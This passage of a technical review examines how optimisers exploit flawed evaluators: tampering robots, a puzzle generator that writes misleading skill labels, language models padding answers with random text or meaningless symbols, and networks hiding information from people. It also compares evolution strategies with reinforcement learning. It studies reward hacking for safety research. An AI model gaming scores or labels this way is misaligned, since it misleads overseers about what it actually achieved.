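The gridworld experimenters also searched for legitimate solutions in the final populations of the quality-diversity runs that used task-specific descriptions. They ranked the candidates by reward and went down the list, discarding those that tampered, until they reached one whose safety score equalled its reward in three trials. Every population contained such a candidate. The number of evaluations needed to find it varied between populations, but the experimenters describe it as reasonable.

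The hidden safety score made this easy because it identified tampering immediately and without error. An inspector who needs half an hour per office robot could examine about 280 of them in the time it takes to rerun the whole simulated search. If more than about 280 exploits rank above the first legitimate solution, patching the fitness function and starting over is quicker, at least once the designer understands the exploit. The experimenters likewise recommend searching the existing population mainly when another search would take too long or could damage a robot.

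When an archive is already sorted by behaviour, an inspector can also use it more efficiently than by going down the ranking. Suppose the grid records where the plant pot ends up. An inspector who finds potting soil in the first robot's container can go straight to the cells in which the pot is still standing. This avoids a new search, even though nobody had thought of the exploit when the original search began.

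An inspector without such a clue has to sample. If 2% of the occupied cells hold legitimate solutions, a random sample needs 149 cells to have a 95% chance of including one. The archive holds so many exploits that an inspector who misses even a small fraction of them can accept more exploits than legitimate solutions.

### False labels in a collection of puzzles

A candidate that can tamper with its score may also be able to tamper with its behaviour description. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in ACES, a system based on MAP-Elites in which a language model writes programming puzzles.

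The fitness of a puzzle is its difficulty, measured as the percentage of 50 attempts by another language model that fail. ACES discards puzzles that the model never solves. The behaviour description is the combination of programming skills that a puzzle requires, which a labelling model chooses from a list of 20. The archive has 21,700 cells, one for each permitted combination.

At each step, ACES picks a target combination of skills at random, takes example puzzles from the three nearest occupied cells, and prompts the generating model for new puzzles that require the target skills. In early experiments, the generating model often wrote simple, generic puzzles but added descriptions that listed the target skills anyway. The labelling model labelled the puzzles according to these descriptions and so assigned them to rare combinations.

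The archive then made the problem worse. An empty cell accepts any solvable puzzle, however easy. Because the mislabelled puzzles occupied sparse parts of the grid, ACES used them as examples more often than others, and new puzzles repeated the misleading descriptions. Dharna and colleagues, whose account differs in some details, report that this happened when the archive started with only three puzzles. Most of the cells filled up, so the collection appeared very varied.

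Pourcel and colleagues solved most of the problem by separating the two tasks. The generating model now writes only the puzzle. A language model that has not seen the target skills then describes the finished puzzle and its solution, and the labelling model works from that description. They caution that any label or score from an AI model remains open to this kind of exploit.

The researchers also checked the variety of the puzzles with a measure that the search had not used. They had several other models convert each puzzle into a list of numbers, then measured the average distance between the lists. This distance would be small for a thousand simple puzzles with different labels.

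Difficulty was harder to fake, but Pourcel and colleagues point out one possible way, which they never observed. A puzzle could accept any answer with a probability of 1 in 50, whether or not it was correct. The puzzle would then have a 64% chance of being "solved" at least once in 50 attempts, and if it was solved exactly once, it would score 98 out of 100.

### Rewarding diversity only in correct answers

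Diversity scores can also be exploited when language models are trained with reinforcement learning rather than evolution. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned one reward for correct answers to school mathematics problems and another for responses that differed from one another. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look diverse.

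The researchers multiplied the diversity reward by a measure of how closely the response matched the question. The model then added random text that was superficially related to the question. This exploit did not occur when a learned model judged the whole response, because the irrelevant text then lowered the quality score.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a simple safeguard, rewarding diversity only in correct solutions. Without it, a model might earn the diversity reward instead of solving the problem, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and different ones are easy to produce. The safeguard would not have stopped the random text, because that text followed correct answers.

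*EliteReplay* (2026) applies the same principle to an archive. A language model proposes several approaches to a problem, and the search tries to find a solution for each. Only solutions that an automatic verifier has accepted can enter the archive, so the verifier protects against wrong solutions, and diversity only determines which accepted solutions the archive keeps. A wrong label can still make the archive look more varied than it is, as in ACES.

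### Collecting exploits in order to repair the evaluator

A designer can also use quality-diversity search to look for exploits and then repair the evaluator. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested models that score each step of a mathematical argument. They started with correct solutions and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the score. Their search used a grid of 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes.

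One model, whose step scores they averaged, had 44 such exploits, spread over ten cells. Most of them padded the argument with plausible checking steps. If an argument has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

m(u − r)/(k + m).

If four steps average 0.6, adding four that average 0.9 raises the overall average to 0.75, even if the answer is now wrong. Shihab and Afrin found only one exploit when they used the lowest step score instead of the average, because adding steps cannot raise the minimum.

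Shihab and Afrin prove that even a nearly full archive can miss a serious exploit, because the share of cells covered puts no limit on how bad the worst exploit in the remaining cells can be. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, where they knew the severity of each cell's worst exploit. After they repaired the 96% of cells that the search had reached, the worst remaining exploit was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start.

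Retraining the model on the exploits in the archive reduced the number of problems for which a new search found exploits from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4. But retraining on randomly chosen exploits, or on only the strongest ones, worked at least as well, so the improvement did not come from the archive's diversity. Every exploit available for retraining was a form of padding, so a diverse collection had little to add.

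## Whether evolution exploits proxies more than other optimisers do

Most of the exploits described so far came from evolutionary searches, but several came from reinforcement learning. In 2019 Lehman asked whether evolutionary methods raise different safety problems from the gradient-based learning behind most modern AI, and left the question open. He suggested the problems might differ because evolution follows no explicit gradient and because some evolutionary methods search for variety instead of optimising a fixed objective.

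A gradient gives the slope of a score with respect to each of a model's parameters, and gradient-based learning repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small step in the direction that raises the score. Supervised learning usually computes the slope by differentiating the score itself. Reinforcement learning needs only the score's value, because it computes how to make high-scoring actions more probable. A third method, best-of-many sampling, generates many independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters.

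### Why evolution might exploit more

Evolution only needs to compare scores, so it can exploit a fault that no slope leads to. Feldt's braking programs earned perfect scores when enormous forces overflowed to zero. Just below the overflow, more force meant a worse score, so a method that followed the slope would have moved away, but a mutation can jump over that region.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated such a jump on an artificial problem with two parameters, where a strip of zero fitness lay across the path to higher scores. An evolution strategy with large mutations crossed the strip because some mutants landed on the far side and scored well, while a method that followed the local slope could not cross. When there were no high scores beyond the strip, the evolution strategy stayed where it was.

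This argument does not distinguish evolution from reinforcement learning, which also discovers things by trial and error. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game in which agents trained by reinforcement learning found several faults in a physics simulator. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the exact angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The agents found this angle even though a slightly different one would have left the ramp in the game.

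Evolution also scores a whole trial at once, without scoring the steps in between. But rewarding each step can cause problems too. One agent learning to play Pokémon Red earned a reward whenever the screen looked new, so it stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens. Reinforcement learning for language models also often gives one reward for a complete response, just as evolution would.

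A third reason is that an evolutionary population can contain many unrelated candidates, which gives it more chances to find a rare exploit than a learner that gradually adjusts one model. This applies to a genetic algorithm that starts from random candidates, but much less to an evolution strategy whose candidates are all slight variations on one model.

### Why it might exploit less

Random mutation is an inefficient way to search a large model. The evolution strategies now used on language models make N mutants of a parent by adding random noise to all its parameters. They score the mutants and move the parent by

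Δθ = (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Here Δθ is the change in the parent's parameters, α sets the step size, and ε_i is the noise that produced mutant i. Z_i is that mutant's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of this movement is useful when the score has a constant slope. On average the parent moves α uphill and about α√((d − 1)/N) sideways, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of mutants. With 7 billion parameters and 30 mutants, it moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill, whereas a step along the exact gradient would go straight uphill.

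Gradient-based learning should therefore find exploits that require many coordinated changes more easily than evolution does. Dharna and colleagues describe two neural networks that translated aerial photographs into maps and back again. Training rewarded reconstructions that closely matched the original photograph, but an ordinary map contains too little detail for a close match. The first network learned to hide the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second learned to read them. Gradient descent adjusted both networks to develop this code, which random mutation would have had little chance of producing.

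A population can also keep alternatives to an exploit, as the quality-diversity searches did when their behaviour descriptions distinguished the alternatives from the exploit. An evolution strategy with a single parent has no archive in which to keep them.

Evolution may have a different protection against exploits. Lehman, Chen and colleagues point out that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of the mutants around the parent, not the parent's own score. Suppose an exploit scores 20 if one parameter lies within 0.1 of a particular value and 0 otherwise, while a legitimate solution scores 10 over a wide range. If the mutation noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, only 38% of the exploit's mutants score 20, so their average is 7.7, below the legitimate solution's 10. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 95% of them score 20, and the exploit has the higher average, at 19.1.

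The effect also appeared in a simulated humanoid whose controller had about 167,000 parameters. Controllers trained with an evolution strategy withstood random changes to their parameters much better than equally good ones trained with a genetic algorithm or a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Since the genetic algorithm is also evolutionary, this robustness is specific to the evolution strategy and not a property of evolution in general.

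But a solution that is robust to mutation can still exploit the proxy. A tall tower falls over regardless of what its neural network does, whereas a small change to a walking creature's network can make it stumble. A bias towards solutions that survive mutation would therefore favour the tower.

### A language model rewarded for short answers

The most direct evidence that evolution strategies exploit less comes from Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to give concise answers. The reward was

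R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|.

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They trained models with each method on only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Each step used 30 mutants for the evolution strategy or 30 sampled responses per question for GRPO, so a run of 1,000 steps scored about 60,000 responses. They repeated each setting four times and tested the trained models on eight other questions.

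They also measured KL divergence, which is larger when a trained model's output probabilities differ more from the original model's. GRPO can subtract a penalty for this divergence from its reward. With no penalty or a very small one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy never produced such strings, even though it had no penalty.

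| Method and setting | Average reward (rescaled) | KL divergence | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

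The averages leave out the models that exploited the reward, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not exploit it. Among the remaining models, the evolution strategy reached similar rewards while changing the model's answers less.

This is a real difference in behaviour, but a mild test of resistance to exploits. The reward depends only on length, so "8" and "#" score the same, and a model that already knows the answer can get the maximum reward by giving it. The experiment therefore shows which of two equally rewarded solutions each method drifted towards, but not what an evolution strategy would do if the exploit scored higher. Qiu and colleagues also tried only three noise levels with four runs each. Finding no exploit in 12 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that exploits the reward in up to 22% of runs.

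Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO chooses each token partly at random, so it can find by chance a symbol that the reward happens to favour, whereas the evolution strategy's mutants always choose the most probable token and vary only in their parameters. The second is that the evolution strategy favours solutions that still score well after mutation. Qiu and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be worked out. One way to separate the two explanations would be to let the mutants choose tokens partly at random too.

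### Replications and objections in 2026

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated a different part of Qiu and colleagues' work, the comparison of accuracy on reasoning tasks. Qiu and colleagues had found evolution strategies well ahead on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Abdi and colleagues tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons.

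Both teams had trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Countdown. The evolution strategy reached similar accuracies, 16.8% in the first study and 15.2% in the second. GRPO reached at most 14.5% in the first and 37.6% in the second. The teams measured accuracy somewhat differently, but the gap between the GRPO results suggests that GRPO could have done much better in the first study, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good settings. If the same was true of the conciseness experiment, some of GRPO's exploits may have come from poor settings.

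The second objection concerns side effects. When Abdi and colleagues kept training on Countdown, the evolution strategy's models got about 10% worse at an older task, even after Countdown accuracy had stopped improving, while GRPO's models stayed stable. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model on four tasks in turn, and the evolution strategy moved its parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. On the first task, the evolution strategy had the lower KL divergence, as in the conciseness experiment. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. A low divergence on the trained task therefore does not rule out changes on other tasks.

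Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used 200 examples per task. With other settings, Ba and colleagues found that models largely kept their earlier abilities and that evolution strategies preserved a wider range of correct solutions. GRPO improved the first answer more, but when a model had 16 or 32 attempts at a problem, the evolution strategy was more likely to solve it at least once. This variety could help a designer who can reliably pick out honest answers, but selecting by a faulty score would lose that advantage.

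Dailey and colleagues' results weaken the argument about surviving mutation. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. For much of the training, all 30 mutants scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. This can happen because the update uses only the mutants' relative scores, and averaging cancels much of the noise. At their settings, the parent's step is also only about an eleventh as long as a typical mutation.

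By the end of training on Sudoku, mutations of the usual size lowered the score by several standard deviations. The evolution strategy had settled on a solution that its own mutations damaged badly, and it might settle on a fragile exploit in the same way. But the puzzles had checkable answers, and the experiment included no exploit that the parent could have adopted or rejected. The other three studies also measured accuracy, forgetting or variety rather than exploitation, so they neither confirm nor refute the result on short answers.

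### Similar exploits from different methods

Alternatively, the choice of optimiser may matter little because the faults lie in the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues support this view with a 2024 experiment by Batra and colleagues, in which a simulated humanoid pushed itself along on its hips. They compare the humanoid with the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows and conclude that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits.

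The two cases are less independent than that conclusion suggests. Batra and colleagues' algorithm, PPGA, combined reinforcement learning with ideas from novelty search. Like the evolutionary search, it looked for gaits at every level of foot contact, and it did so without the usual rule against falling. The comparison is good evidence that similar requests and similar gaps in the rules produce similar exploits. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, for which the hide-and-seek agents are a better example.

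Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared how well several methods find exploits. They built 72 simulated systems of rules. Thirty-two reproduced real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those into fictional worlds. In an airline example, a traveller could save money by booking a cheap connecting flight and leaving at the stopover. A language model proposed strategies and a simulator scored them. The simulator's model was also used separately to judge whether the strategies matched known loopholes. Each method could test the same number of strategies.

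| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-many sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

On average across all 72 systems, sampling found 53% of the known loopholes, evolution 55% and reinforcement learning 56%. Reinforcement learning did better on the real regulations, where 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolution. Its loopholes also survived longer as the rules were tightened. But only reinforcement learning changed the language model's parameters. The evolutionary method used an unchanged model to combine and mutate text, so the experiment does not test evolution strategies of the kind Qiu and colleagues used.

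Best-of-many sampling selects exploits even without learning or breeding, because a larger sample, like a larger search, is more likely to include a rare exploit. Evolution and reinforcement learning can also make an exploit more common and refine it, which sampling cannot do.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 scaling laws describe how far such selection can go before it does harm. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller proxy models learned from its judgements. The experimenters then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Writing D for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted

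gold score = D(a − bD) for best-of-many sampling, and

gold score = D(a − b ln D) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants a and b differ between the methods. Both curves rise and then fall. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than sampling, both to improve and to overshoot, so equal divergence does not mean equal pressure on the proxy. That is a further reason for caution about comparing GRPO and evolution strategies by their KL divergence.

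Sampling also reaches its limits sooner than training. The best of n responses has a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 responses. Reaching a divergence of 20 would take more than a billion responses. Longer training does not have this limit, but it can still lead to a decline. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They extended useful training by changing the evaluator rather than the optimiser. A language model looked for undesirable habits that the reward encouraged and wrote penalties for them.

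### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The evaluator has to be the same for every method, including the rules for ending a trial, any penalties, and whether a model chooses its tokens at random. It should also contain exploits that score higher than legitimate solutions, and there should be an independent way to recognise them. Otherwise a method may look safe only because no exploit would have raised its score.

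The search budget is harder to equalise. Qiu and colleagues matched the number of responses, while Ba and colleagues matched computation, which allowed 32 mutants for every 8 GRPO responses because GRPO also has to calculate gradients. Both choices are valid, but they can favour different methods, as the equal-budget comparison of evolution with independent sampling showed. A fair comparison also requires similar effort in tuning each method's settings.

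All the methods should start from the same model. A genetic algorithm that starts from random networks and a GRPO run that starts from a capable language model differ in too many ways for a comparison of their exploit rates to mean much. The shared model should preferably have had no earlier reinforcement learning, which could have taught it exploits or hidden how they develop. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of exploits in reinforcement learning, used two older language models for this reason.

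Finally, the experimenters should compare true performance at the same proxy score, because a weak optimiser may avoid exploits only by never reaching the scores at which they appear. Suppose one method reaches a score of 90 and exploits the evaluator in 30% of runs, while another stops at 60 and exploits it in 10%. The second is safer for a fixed budget, but it might exploit the evaluator just as often if it ran until it reached 90. A designer who will stop at a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal budgets, while one who will continue until the score is high enough needs a comparison at equal scores. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 30% would take about 60 runs of each method, far more than the four per setting in the conciseness experiment.
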